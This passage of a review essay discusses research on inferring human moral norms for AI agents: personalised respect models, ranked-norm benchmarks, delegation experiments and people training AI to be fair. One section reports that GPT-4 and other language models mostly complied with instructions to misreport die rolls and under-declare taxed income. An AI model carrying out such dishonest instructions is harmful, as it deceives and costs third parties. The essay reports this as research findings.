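|---|---|---|
| Enters the neighbour's orchard | Disrespectful | Doesn't matter |
| Picks up garbage there | Doesn't matter | Respectful |
| Leaves the neighbour's apples | Doesn't matter | Respectful |
| Goes home and picks its own apples | Doesn't undo the trespass | Doesn't matter |
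| Score for the run | 0 | 1 |

In a second run, the agent stays home, picks its own apples and ignores all the garbage. Maya's score is 1 and Tom's is 0. If half of all participants judged like Maya and half like Tom, a single model trained on everyone's answers would rate the two runs about equally, as happened with the pooled records at the two gates. Blair and colleagues want a separate model for each person so that a group can see such a conflict before deciding how to settle it.

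### How accurate the scores were

After the dialogue, every participant labelled the same 50 runs. The researchers used 30 of these to train small neural networks for comparison, and tested all the models on the other 20. They reported balanced accuracy for the orchard because one label was much more common there. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on respectful runs and its accuracy on disrespectful runs, so a model that always gives the same answer gets 50% on this measure.

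| Model | Examples per participant | Orchard (balanced accuracy) | Car dilemmas (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflective dialogue | 4 (orchard) or 6 (cars) | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without it | 4 or 6 | 59% | 53% |
| Separate neural network for each participant | 30 | 59% | 79% |
| One neural network for all participants | 30 | 48% | 77% |

In the orchard study, the dialogue added 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 5 to 13), but I would not attribute all of that gain to reflection.

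Blair and colleagues explain in the longer account that the model without the dialogue used the answers the same participant gave before she reflected. The full system therefore had more text about her as well as a more considered view. A control group that spent the extra minutes explaining more runs, without the dialogue, would have separated the effects of the two.

For the car dilemmas, by contrast, both kinds of neural network did better than the language model once they had 30 labelled examples per person. The researchers had already turned each dilemma into 26 numbers, such as the difference in how many people of each type would die, so these networks didn't have to discover what was relevant. When the networks had to learn from pictures instead, the separate ones fell to 67%, while the shared one stayed at 77%. According to a caption in the 2024 account, the dialogue system "consistently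 outperforms other approaches" here, but these figures contradict that. The system did need fewer examples. It beat the language model without reflection by 12 points, but with nine participants the interval runs from 4 to 27.

Blair and colleagues did not train an agent on any of these scores. They point to earlier research in which trained agents were more accurate when the reward model was more accurate. That is weak support, because training pushes an agent towards whatever scores 1, including runs that the reward model has misjudged. Suppose one run in five is respectful and the reward model judges 68% of both kinds correctly. Only about 35% of the runs it approves would then be respectful. Training would also require querying a language model an enormous number of times. Blair and colleagues suggest having the language model write the reward as a short program instead, which would need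 less computation but be less flexible.

The study used gpt-3.5, according to the 2025 paper, and GPT-4 Turbo for the guesses about features, according to the 2024 account. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes with the same transcripts, so the 68% figure doesn't show how well the method could work now.

### What thirty people can support

The participants' conversations contained 12 different features of respectful behaviour. One person used only one, whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three people used seven each. Only one pair of participants used the same set of features. On average, two participants shared about 36% of the features that either of them used. The average was 46% in the car study, where eight of the nine participants wanted to minimise deaths and eight considered whether pedestrians were obeying the law.

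Their labels differed too. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters, was 0.336 for the orchard and 0.460 for the cars. It is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. If the labels had been evenly split, 0.336 would mean that two participants agreed on about two runs in three. (The discussion in the 2024 account gives 0.23 for the orchard, but the results in both versions give 0.336.)

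Blair and colleagues conclude that people mean different things by respect. Their best evidence is that the shared network did no better than chance when trained on 630 examples, while separate networks reached 59% with only 30 each. If the disagreement were only noise, pooling the data should have helped. But nobody labelled the same run twice, so we can't tell from the study how much of the disagreement comes from people contradicting themselves, as Boerstler and colleagues found some respondents did in their kidney study.

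All 30 participants came from the University of Waterloo, and their average age was about 24 in the orchard study and 26 in the car study. Their answers show that people in similar circumstances can disagree about whether the same behaviour is respectful, and a more varied group would probably disagree more. The sample is far too small to show how common any definition is, or which one a public orchard robot should follow. The accuracy measured for each participant is also imprecise. If only four of a participant's 20 test runs had the rarer label, one mistake among those four would lower her balanced accuracy by 12.5 points.

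### Whether reflection reveals a judgement or creates one

Blair and colleagues called the first part of the dialogue the "preference clarification loop" in 2024 and the "preference construction loop" in 2025. The first name suggests that the participant already has a view and needs help expressing it, and the second that she forms it during the dialogue. Their stated position in 2025 is between the two, that people have underlying values but have to work out what those values imply in an unfamiliar situation.

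The interviews give some support to the idea of construction. Several participants began with a simple definition, often about staying within boundaries, and changed it after seeing runs it handled badly. The paper cites five participants as having reconsidered because of the language model's suggestions. Another expanded their definition after seeing examples but was not swayed by the suggestions.

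The gain in accuracy doesn't show whether the dialogue revealed what participants already cared about or gave them new concerns, because they labelled the test runs afterwards. The full transcript would predict Maya's labels better than her first answers did whether she had always cared about garbage or had never thought about it until the language model brought it up. The dialogue may even have produced some of the variety that the study reports, since the researchers found the 12 features in conversations where the model had been proposing features.

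The car study is better evidence for revelation. Only one of the nine participants went back to revise their explanations, and one said that their rules had stayed the same throughout, but the dialogue still seemed to improve the predictions. Blair and colleagues infer that reflection helps people communicate their views even when those views are fixed. Some judgements may be hard to communicate even with reflection. One participant decided three or four hard cases on "first instinct" or "vibes", so there was little reasoning for a transcript to record.

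A researcher could separate the two explanations by having people label the same runs before and after the dialogue, giving different groups different suggestions, and asking everyone again a few weeks later. If each group's labels moved towards what the model had suggested, the suggestions would be partly shaping the norm. A judgement formed this way isn't necessarily worse than a first reaction, and people often want to think before they answer a moral question. But whoever chooses the suggestions then has some influence over the norm, and participants may not notice it.

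### When designers rank the norms

Some participants ranked their features by importance. In *MoralityGym*, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) make such rankings explicit and train agents under them, but they wrote the rankings themselves. Their benchmark has 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments about whether to sacrifice some people to save others from a runaway trolley.

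Each norm prescribes or prohibits something and has a force, a number that fixes its place in the ranking. A function M measures how well a policy π follows the norm, from 0 to 1. The policy's overall score is a weighted average:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i w_i M_i(\pi)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_{i-1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ge i} w_j\Big)$$

The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and β is the smallest difference in M that should count. If β is 0.01, two norms have weights of 200 and 1, and with six norms the top one weighs about 21 billion times as much as the bottom one.

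In one world, five people will die if the agent does nothing. It can pull a lever, which kills three others instead, or push a bystander onto the track, which kills only him. One norm forbids causing harm by a personal act such as a push, and the other says to minimise deaths. The formula gives these scores:

| What the agent does | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm comes first | Score if minimising deaths comes first |
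|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pulls the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Pushes the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Reversing the ranking turns the worst act into the best. The first ranking also makes the score hard to interpret, since letting two more people die lowers it by only 0.002. The priority isn't quite absolute, because under the same formula an agent that pulls the lever but has a 0.1% chance of pushing the bystander instead scores higher than one that does nothing.

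Rosen and colleagues tested four rankings. One puts harm to humans first, then harm to animals, then harm to robots. Another adds a norm against personal harm above each of these, and the remaining two also give some weight to the agent's own safety. Rosen and colleagues justify the rankings with research in psychology and moral philosophy, without surveying anyone. They adapt their definition of a norm from one by Bello and Malle that includes how prevalent the norm is in a community. *MoralityGym* replaces prevalence with a measure of how far the agent's policy follows the norm, so the definition no longer refers to other people. Rosen and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Malle and others which, according to its title, found that people apply different moral norms to humans and robots. A ranking based on how people judge one another may therefore be the wrong one for a robot.

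Under the ordinary reward, an agent gains 100 points for reaching a goal, loses 100 if it comes to harm, and loses a small amount for each step. Harm to the people on the tracks doesn't affect the reward. An agent trained on this reward alone scored between 0.02 and 0.52 across the 14 published combinations of ranking and scenario, and in 12 of them it did worse than an agent that moved at random. In the standard lever case, it scored 0.04 while the random agent scored 0.30, probably because random moves sometimes pull the lever.

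The agent that received the ordinary reward minus a penalty for breaking the norms did best in all 14 combinations, with scores from 0.79 to almost 1. The penalty used the same weights as the test, so the result shows that an agent can learn a ranking that someone has written into its reward. Two other methods were designed to maximise the ordinary reward while keeping the moral cost below a limit. One did fairly well, with scores from 0.47 to 0.91, but the other scored below the random agent in 13 combinations. Part of the failure may be due to the researchers setting the limit at zero, which no policy can meet in a dilemma where somebody always dies.

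Designers could use the same formula with rankings that come from respondents. Some of the orchard participants' views would fit it if the norms were reworded. For example, a person who excuses trespass when the neighbour trespassed first could rank "never be the first to trespass" instead of "never trespass". But the formula requires every norm to have a different force, so a respondent who considers two norms equally important can't say so. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes tragic dilemmas, in which neither norm outweighs the other.

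## Programming a delegate: group contributions and reports of die rolls

In delegation experiments, people set the policy themselves, whereas in the studies described so far a researcher or a model had to infer it from what people clicked, demonstrated or said. Each participant sets up a delegate before a task starts and cannot change it partway through, and the participant's earnings depend on what the delegate does. The delegates are simple programs, and the researchers decide which settings participants can choose.

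### Six players and a shared target

In a collective-risk dilemma, a group has to contribute enough money to prevent a loss that would hit all its members, as in some models of climate change. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used a version in which six players start with 40 units of money each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reaches 120 units, the players keep their remaining money; otherwise, there is a 90% chance that they all lose it.

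A fair share is 2 units per round, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each player has a 10% chance of keeping 40, worth 4 on average. A player does best if he contributes nothing and the others still reach the target.

Some participants chose a delegate from a menu of five agents, which the researchers labelled only with letters. Three always gave a fixed amount (0, 2 or 4). The other two reacted to the total that the other five players had given in the previous round. One contributed only if that total was 10 or less, and the other only if it was 10 or more.

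Other participants configured an agent with five settings: a threshold, a contribution for the first round, and contributions for when the others' total in the previous round is above, equal to or below the threshold. (The paper counts 810 possible configurations, but a threshold from 0 to 20 in steps of 2 has 11 values, which makes 891.)

Suppose a participant sets the threshold at 10 and the first contribution at 2. She programs her agent to give 0 in later rounds if the other players gave more than 10 in total in the previous round, 2 if they gave exactly 10, and 4 if they gave less. In round 1 the agent gives 2 and the other five players give 6 in total. Since 6 is below the threshold, the agent gives 4 in round 2. If the others give 12 in round 2, it gives nothing in round 3. Fernández Domingos and colleagues call this agent compensating because it gives more when others give less, and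 they call an agent reciprocating if it gives more when others do. If all six players used this compensating agent, the other five would always give exactly 10 in total, so each agent would keep giving 2 and the group would reach 120 in the last round.

| Who made the contributions | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people playing directly | 12 | 8 (66.7%) |
| Six agents chosen from the menu | 15 | 13 (87%) |
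| Six agents configured by participants | 8 | 7 (87.5%) |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 11 (68.8%) |

There were so few groups that one more failure among the eight with configured agents would have lowered their success rate to 75%. Overall, the groups that delegated succeeded 20 times out of 23, compared with 8 out of 12 for people playing directly. If delegation made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in six. In addition, the groups of people playing directly came from an experiment the team had already published.

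Participants who chose from the menu picked the agent that always gives 4 and the reciprocating agent more often than a model based on direct play had predicted, and less often picked the agent that never gives. Among the 48 people who configured an agent, 41% made one that compensates, 31% made one that always gives 2, and 8% made one that never gives. Fernández Domingos and colleagues consider compensating mostly selfish, because a player who compensates is happy to let others contribute and gives no more than necessary. So a group can succeed even if its members have not programmed their agents to be very generous.

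They attribute the higher success rate to the delegate acting as a commitment device. Someone who plays directly may intend to give her fair share, see another player give nothing, and stop contributing because she feels betrayed. A delegate carries out the plan she made before anyone had let her down. Most participants still said they would rather play for themselves next time, but those who had configured an agent were more willing to delegate again than those who had picked one from the menu.

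The agents in the mixed groups came from groups that had succeeded with configured agents, but including them didn't raise the success rate. In the groups that failed, 80% of the human players, a sample of only 15 people, thought the humans had contributed more, although the agents had contributed very slightly more.

### Aiming at the target and missing

Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, ran a larger version online, with 460 people in 115 groups of four. Players again started with 40 coins and had ten rounds, but the target was 80 and a group that missed it had only a 50% chance of losing everything. If everyone contributes a fair share of 20 coins, each player is certain to keep the other 20. If no one gives anything, each player has an even chance of keeping 40, which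 also averages 20, so a group could reasonably decide to take the risk.

Some groups played directly and others delegated. Groups had either three possible contributions per round (0, 2 or 4) or five (0 to 4). A participant who delegated set her agent's first contribution and then filled in a table with a response to each average contribution the others might make. She also filled in a second table and chose how much money the common account should hold before the agent switched to it. With five possible contributions, she had 12 settings to choose. Only 32 of the 284 people who delegated entered the same response throughout the first table, so most of them wanted an agent that reacts to others.

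People who delegated contributed something in more rounds than people who played directly. With three options, their groups also collected more money in total, but their success rate did not differ significantly from that of groups playing directly. With five options, about half of the delegating groups reached the target, compared with 91% of the groups playing directly (20 of 22).

Terrucha and colleagues attribute this to imprecision. With five options, the delegating groups' totals averaged close to 80 but varied widely. If one group collects 70 and another 90, the average is 80, but the first group fails and the second spends 10 coins it could have kept. People who played directly could watch the account and adjust their contributions during the game, so most of their groups finished close to the target.

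The compensating agent from the six-player game shows how such an error can arise. Suppose five players use it and the sixth uses an agent that never gives. In round 1 the five agents give 2 each. For each of them, the other players' total is only 8, so in round 2 they all give 4. That total is then 16, so in round 3 they all give nothing, and they continue to alternate between 4 and 0. After ten rounds they have collected 110, which is 10 short, although each has given more than a fair share. Five people choosing for themselves would probably have noticed by round 9 that they were behind.

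Neither experiment let participants refer to the round number in an agent's settings, so nobody could write "if we are short in the last round, give as much as you can", which many may have wanted. Some of the delegates' imprecision therefore comes from the researchers' choice of settings.

After the game, participants learned unexpectedly that they would play again with the same people. They saw what each member had earned, and those who had delegated also saw how the others had set up their agents and could change their own. With three options, people whose group had failed programmed larger contributions, and people whose group had succeeded programmed smaller ones. The average total of delegating groups fell from 91.78 to 79.85, but group totals still varied widely around the average. An average of 79.85 is also risky, since a group that collects 79 fails. With five options, delegating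 groups still succeeded less often than groups playing directly, whose success rate was again 91%.

Groups that played directly and failed the first time tended to collect less the second time. Terrucha and colleagues suspect that these players held a grudge, and that people who delegated decided in a "cold" state and treated low contributions more as mistakes. But only seven of the groups that played directly had failed, so the evidence for a grudge is weak.

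The two studies differ in group size, the risk of loss and partly in the number of options, so it is hard to tell why delegation looked better in the earlier one. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that all three may matter. For example, when players can give only 0, 2 or 4, anyone who wants to give less than a fair share in a round has to give nothing, which may provoke the others. With five options, a fairly selfish player can give 1. This would help people who play directly more than those who delegate, because only people who play directly can take offence during the game.

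### Deciding before the offer arrives

Using a delegate differs from playing directly in at least two ways, since a machine acts and the person decides in advance. In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) tried to separate the effects of these two differences. They used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. They also used the impunity game, in which the proposer keeps his part even if the responder refuses. The participants were real people, but their partners' moves were scripted.

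In one experiment, 197 people divided 20 lottery tickets. They offered an average of 7.22 tickets when they programmed an agent to make the offer and 6.39 when they made it directly. In another, 198 people received an offer of 2 or 3 of the 20 tickets. They accepted 62% of the time when they responded directly and 39% of the time when they had programmed an agent in advance with a response to every possible offer. Those who refused gave up the tickets they had been offered. Participants also felt more distant from their partners when they used an agent, although earlier research had linked such distance to less fairness.

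A third experiment involved no agent. Participants stated before the interaction what they would do in every situation that might arise, which economists call the strategy method. They showed more concern for fairness, as people had when they programmed an agent, so the increase may have little to do with machines.

de Melo and colleagues think that people who have to consider many cases at once want their answers to be consistent, and that they use social norms to make them so. An even split, for instance, provides an answer to every offer. This explanation suits the responders, who filled in a whole list of cases. It suits the proposers less well, because their programming consisted of telling the agent what to offer, and the effect on them was much weaker. The strategy method doesn't always change behaviour, either. One study that de Melo and colleagues cite found no difference in the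 Prisoner's Dilemma.

However, proposers offered less when they believed their partner was an agent acting for a person (6.34 tickets) than when they believed it was a person (7.27 tickets). If everyone used delegates, this would roughly cancel out the extra generosity people show when programming their own.

In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), the same three researchers later studied self-driving cars in a social dilemma. People programmed their cars to cooperate more than they did when driving themselves. The explanation is that programming makes the selfish short-term reward less noticeable. Personal experience also influenced how people programmed the cars. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies reports in *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) that the study had 1,225 volunteers.

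### Reporting die rolls through a machine

Programming a machine made people less honest in a task where lying earned them money. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, showed participants ten die rolls on a screen, asked them to report the results, and paid them one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so reporting honestly earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

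Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others instructed a program to do it in one of three ways:

- With rules, they entered the number that the program should report for each of the six possible rolls.
- With training data, they chose one of three sets of example reports. One was honest, one sometimes exaggerated, and one always gave a six.
- With a goal, they set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The program then altered randomly chosen rolls until they added up to the total for that position.

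In the first study, 597 people used the method the researchers assigned them. In the second, with 801 people, those assigned to a program could still choose to report the rolls themselves. About half did, and the second study's figures for programs cover only those who used one.

| How the rolls were reported | What counted as honest | Honest participants | 95% interval, first study | 95% interval, second study |
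|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | Every report matches the roll | About 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Rules | Every rule matches the roll | About 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Training data | Choosing the honest examples | About 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Goal | Setting the dial to "maximize accuracy" | About 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would cheat more with training data or a goal. Their reasoning is that cheating has a moral cost, because people don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" can't avoid seeing that she has ordered a lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit has never mentioned lying, and she can tell herself that the program decided how to reach the goal. Training data falls in between, since the examples show the cheating but another person produced them. (People can also change their own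 behaviour when they know it will train an AI.)

The researchers had not expected honesty to drop from 95% to 75% among people who wrote rules, since these participants had to spell out every lie and could not rely on vague instructions. Honesty may have dropped simply because the program did the reporting, or because participants decided only once instead of facing the temptation to lie ten times.

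The size of the effect depends partly on how the researchers counted cheating. They counted every position of the seven-position dial except "maximize accuracy" as cheating. Participants did not set the dial at random, but if they had, only one in seven (14%) would have appeared honest, which is about the share in the table. Between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as they could, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, while random settings would have produced one in six. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers themselves, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

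It is unclear whether vagueness caused the cheating. The dial and the training data also differ from the rules by offering people a ready-made way to cheat. A participant who sees a setting called "maximize profit" may conclude that the researchers consider it legitimate. Questions about guilt and responsibility at the end of each study might have helped decide between these explanations, but Köbis and colleagues found no clear pattern in the answers.

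### Instructions in plain words

The next study partly tests whether the chance to be vague is enough to make people cheat, because ordinary language allows vague instructions without suggesting any. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for a human agent and for a language model, and also report the rolls themselves. By the writers' own account, about 25% of the instructions were dishonest, the same as with explicit rules and far below the 85% for the dial. Independent readers put the figure at 40%. This makes it more likely that the dial's high rate came partly from the options it displayed. The comparison is imperfect, though, because participants who also reported the rolls themselves may have wanted to be consistent.

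People asked for no more cheating from the language model than from the human agents, but the model complied more often. Only 42% of human agents complied with a request to cheat as much as possible, even though they could earn a bonus by following instructions, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In another task, participants earned money and then had to declare it, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross as a tax. Human agents complied with 26% of the requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 with 61%. People also asked the machine to cheat slightly more in this task. On average, they wanted it to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0%.

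GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also mostly complied. In the die-roll task, reminders about fairness and integrity had little effect on these three models. Only an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, added at the end of the participant's instructions, made most of their reports honest. These models are all old now, and later ones may refuse more often. A human agent who refuses adds a second moral judgement to the owner's, but when a program is obedient, the owner's instructions are the whole target policy, and the program does whatever the interface led her to ask for.

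### The owner's interest and everyone's rule

Deciding in advance removes something different in each task, which may be why delegation seems to improve behaviour in some studies and worsen it in others. In the ultimatum game, a responder who has already decided no longer has two actual tickets in front of her to take. In the contribution game, a player who has already decided can't stop giving when she gets angry. In both games, deciding in the moment involves a temptation to depart from a norm. With the die, reporting in the moment seems to help people follow the norm. Nearly everyone who had to type in each number told the truth, perhaps because lying would have meant entering a false number themselves, which people using a program didn't have to do.

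Moral distance fits this account if distance alone is not enough to cause selfishness. In de Melo and colleagues' work, people felt further from their partners when they used an agent, but still acted more fairly. They had to state an offer or a refusal outright. In the die-roll task, the most cheating came from an interface that instead let people ask for the benefit without stating the act. None of these studies gave players in a collective-risk game a dial from "help the group" to "maximize my payoff". That would be worth trying, to see whether players stay as cooperative as they were when they filled in a table of responses.

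Another difference is how far the owner's interest conflicts with everyone else's. Suppose the other five players in the game with a 90% risk each give 2 every round. Without the owner's contribution, they collect only 100 and miss the target of 120. He keeps 4 on average if he gives nothing and 20 if he gives his share. The same agent is then best for him and best for the group, so his choice of it tells us little about his moral views. But if the other five each give 4 every round until the target is met, they reach it in six rounds without him. He can then keep all 40 by giving nothing, while each of them keeps 16.

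The game with a 50% risk better separates self-interest from concern for others. If three players always give 2, the fourth has an expected payoff of 20 whether he does the same or gives nothing, but giving nothing cuts the others' expected payoff from 20 to 10 each. Contributing here is therefore better evidence of concern for the others, although he may just dislike risk. In the die-roll task, lying costs the other participants nothing, so only the norm of honesty conflicts with "best for me".

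Participants in these experiments set up an agent that would earn money for them. They were not asked how an agent ought to act, so their policies mix self-interest with whatever norms they felt bound by. People's answers could change a good deal with the question. In six surveys about self-driving cars, which Science in the Classroom reproduces in *Driving on autopilot*, participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers at all costs. They also disapproved of a law requiring the sacrificial kind. A developer who learned from the cars people buy would train a very different policy from one who asked what other people's cars should do.

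An experimenter could ask for the general rule and keep money at stake by having each participant configure one agent that every member of her group must use. If that agent never gives, she would end up with 4 units on average, and if it always gives 2, she would end up with 20. She would therefore gain nothing by programming it to exploit the others. This design would not work for the die rolls, because a group whose agents all report sixes earns more. For those, the experimenter would need to ask participants separately whether they think anyone's agent should lie, and their answers would not affect their pay.

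## Refusing unfair offers to teach an AI fairness

When people program a delegate, their own earnings depend on how they tell it to treat others. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool at Washington University in St. Louis have studied a different arrangement, in which people play a game for money themselves and know that an AI will learn from their choices. Because the AI may later deal with someone else, a participant can give up money now to improve how it treats a stranger.

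### What a refusal costs

The game is the ultimatum game from the delegation experiments, where both players get nothing if the responder refuses the offer. When the offer is $2 out of $10, refusing costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but *Neural mechanisms underlying social conformity in an ultimatum game* cites research in which responders refused offers of around 20% about half the time and proposers offered 40% on average.

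A refusal is therefore a costly sanction, because the responder gives up money to punish a proposer who broke a norm of fair division. Refusals at that rate also make fairness profitable. A proposer who offers $2 keeps $8 half the time, an average of $4, while one who offers an even split that everybody accepts keeps $5.

### Refusing more when an AI is learning

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) ran two online experiments in which every participant was a responder. Each person received 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half supposedly from an AI and half from another participant. The researchers classed offers of $1 to $3 as unfair and $4 to $6 as fair.

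In the first experiment, the researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI, which the participants would meet in a follow-up session within the next few weeks. In every round, these participants saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". A control group of 103 people played the same game without any mention of training. The first group refused more unfair offers than the control group, but the two groups treated fair offers alike.

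Participants may have refused unfair offers to earn more later, when they would meet the AI they had trained. The follow-up session paid them 15% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, compared with 5% in the first session, so they could gain by teaching the AI to make better offers. To test this, the second experiment added a group who were told that other participants would meet the AI they trained, but that they never would. This group refused unfair offers about as often as people who expected to meet the AI themselves, and both groups refused more often than the 101 people in the control group.

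Treiman and colleagues show the acceptance rates only in graphs, but their test statistics roughly indicate the size of the effect. The last column of the table converts these statistics into standard deviations, a measure of how much participants differ in how often they refuse unfair offers.

| Experiment | People training the AI | Who would meet the AI | Extra refusals of unfair offers, compared with the control group |
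|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110 | The participant | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Second | 127 | The participant | 0.62 standard deviations |
| Second | 107 | Other participants | 0.69 standard deviations |

The first two rows describe the same condition, so the direction of the effect looks reliable, but its size looks much less so. In the second experiment, the trainers also refused more of the offers the researchers classed as fair, probably because they turned down more offers of $4. Some trainers were apparently teaching a stricter norm than the researchers had in mind.

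In these experiments, a participant who refused every unfair offer lost only about 5 cents on average compared with one who accepted everything, assuming each amount came up equally often. Treiman and colleagues point out that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, so the effect might shrink or vanish if refusing cost a day's wages. Also, only the trainers saw the picture of a webcam, which may have made them behave better simply because they felt watched. A control group with the same picture and a different caption would have shown whether it did.

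It made no difference whether the unfair offer came from an AI or a person. Most earlier studies found that people tolerate more unfairness from a machine, and in *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), people who thought they were facing an AI also made more economically rational decisions. Treiman and colleagues suggest that their anonymous silhouettes may not have provoked the anger that a human face does. If people excuse an AI's low offers, they will teach it a laxer standard than the one they apply to each other.

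### A habit that outlasts the training

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same game, each with roughly 200 to 300 people according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants again changed their behaviour to train the AI to be fair, whether or not they could benefit from it.

The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them that this time no AI would learn from their responses. Those who had trained an AI before kept to their new behaviour. Treiman and colleagues conclude that it had become a habit. They may be right, but people who remember turning down $3 may also want to be consistent, or may have decided while training the AI that $3 is too little. There was only one return session, so we also don't know how long the change lasts.

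TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes a variant in which participants learned that nobody in the study would ever meet the AI they trained, and the results were much the same. This counts against the idea that people refuse low offers to help others, because there was nobody to help. It also counts against another explanation that Treiman and colleagues had raised, that people train the AI to be fair in the hope that others will do the same for them. Kool told WashU that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences" and that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

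### When accepting would pay twice

In those experiments, a selfish person who expected to meet the AI had a reason to refuse low offers. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) removed that reason in three further experiments by having participants train an AI responder. In the follow-up session, the AI would answer offers from the participant or from other people.

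If the AI copies its trainer, a trainer who accepts $1 out of $10 earns $1 now and can later offer the AI $1 and keep $9. A trainer who refuses everything below $4 earns nothing from those offers now and can keep at most $6 later. Participants rejected unfair offers even when the AI would be answering their own proposals, though accepting would earn them more money in both sessions.

Treiman and colleagues infer that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation. The result does show that participants weren't calculating how to earn the most, but a person can also refuse $1 after careful thought, because she believes that nobody should accept such an offer. Intuitive and deliberate refusals look the same, so to tell them apart, an experimenter could put some participants under time pressure and ask others to write down their reasons before choosing.

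Whether they knew it or not, these participants were also teaching the AI to enforce fairness, since an AI that refuses low offers punishes the people who make them. In a mathematical model from *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026), strict AI responders spread fairness through a population more effectively than generous AI proposers.

### A bias to remove, or the judgement that was wanted

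People in these experiments demonstrated the norm they wanted the AI to follow, which differed from their ordinary behaviour. Whether this is a problem depends on what the developer wants the data for. Suppose a woman accepts an offer of $2 half the time when no AI is learning from her, but only 30% of the time when one is. A system trained on the choices she makes while an AI is learning will underestimate how often she accepts such offers in daily life. But those choices may be the better evidence if the developer wants to know what an AI ought to offer her.

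Treiman and colleagues mostly treat the change as a bias. Developers often assume that recorded behaviour shows what people prefer, an assumption that fails for these records. Trainers may also have worse aims than fairness. In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay taught it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and the company shut it down within 16 hours. Even well-meaning trainers disagree about what is fair outside games where they divide a fixed sum. The 2023 participants also never learned how the AI would use their choices, so they had to guess. Someone who expects the AI to maximise its own earnings has reason to punish it harder than someone who expects it to imitate what people consider fair.

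Treiman and colleagues also worry about AI "designed to make optimal decisions", where optimal means earning the most money, which is the "best for me" reading from the orchard example. If the aim is instead a policy that people think is right, their willingness to lose money for it is a reason to favour the data. A person's ordinary choices mix her norms with her need for cash, her mood and her guess about what she can get away with. A developer who corrected for the effect of training would remove the part of her answer in which she said how the AI should behave.

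People also change what they do when they teach by example. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments in which participants who were teaching a task acted in systematically different ways from people who were just doing it. *Communication in Action*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, describes more generally how a person who knows someone is watching can choose her actions to change what the observer believes. In the orchard, a villager who is teaching might go up to her neighbour's open gate, look in and turn back. An agent that assumes she is only trying to get home will conclude that she likes visiting gates, while an agent that knows she is teaching will learn that the trees are off limits even when nothing blocks the way.

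For a moral target, then, it seems better to keep the change and tell the learner about it. It is unclear whether these refusals were considered judgements. The variant in which nobody would meet the AI suggests that some participants reacted to the word "train" without thinking about what would follow. A developer could check by showing each person the offers an AI would make after learning from their choices and asking whether they approve.

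A person who refuses unfair offers to teach an AI fairness might well not approve of what it learns. Suppose an AI proposes how to split $10, and responders accept every offer of $4 but refuse 20% of offers of $2. If the AI maximises its own money, it will keep offering $2, which earns it $6.40 on average, compared with $6 from offering $4. It switches to $4 only when responders refuse more than a quarter of the $2 offers, and it then stays at $4 even if they all think an even split is fair, because refusals affect its choice only by reducing what it earns.

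### Praise and punishment as messages

An AI that treats a refusal as a loss to avoid misses what the responder was trying to tell it. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Social is special* that psychologists have often made a similar assumption about people. On that view, praise and punishment work through the same mechanisms that teach an animal where to find food, and a teacher uses them to make the right behaviour rewarding.

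Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, compared this with the hypothesis that teachers use rewards and punishments to communicate, and found that the evidence favoured communication. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, a forerunner of that work, tested the two ideas by having people train a virtual animal. People gave feedback on isolated actions in one experiment and while the animal was learning in the other. In both, a model in which people use rewards and punishments to comment on the action just taken fitted their feedback better than one in which the learner tries to collect as much reward as possible.

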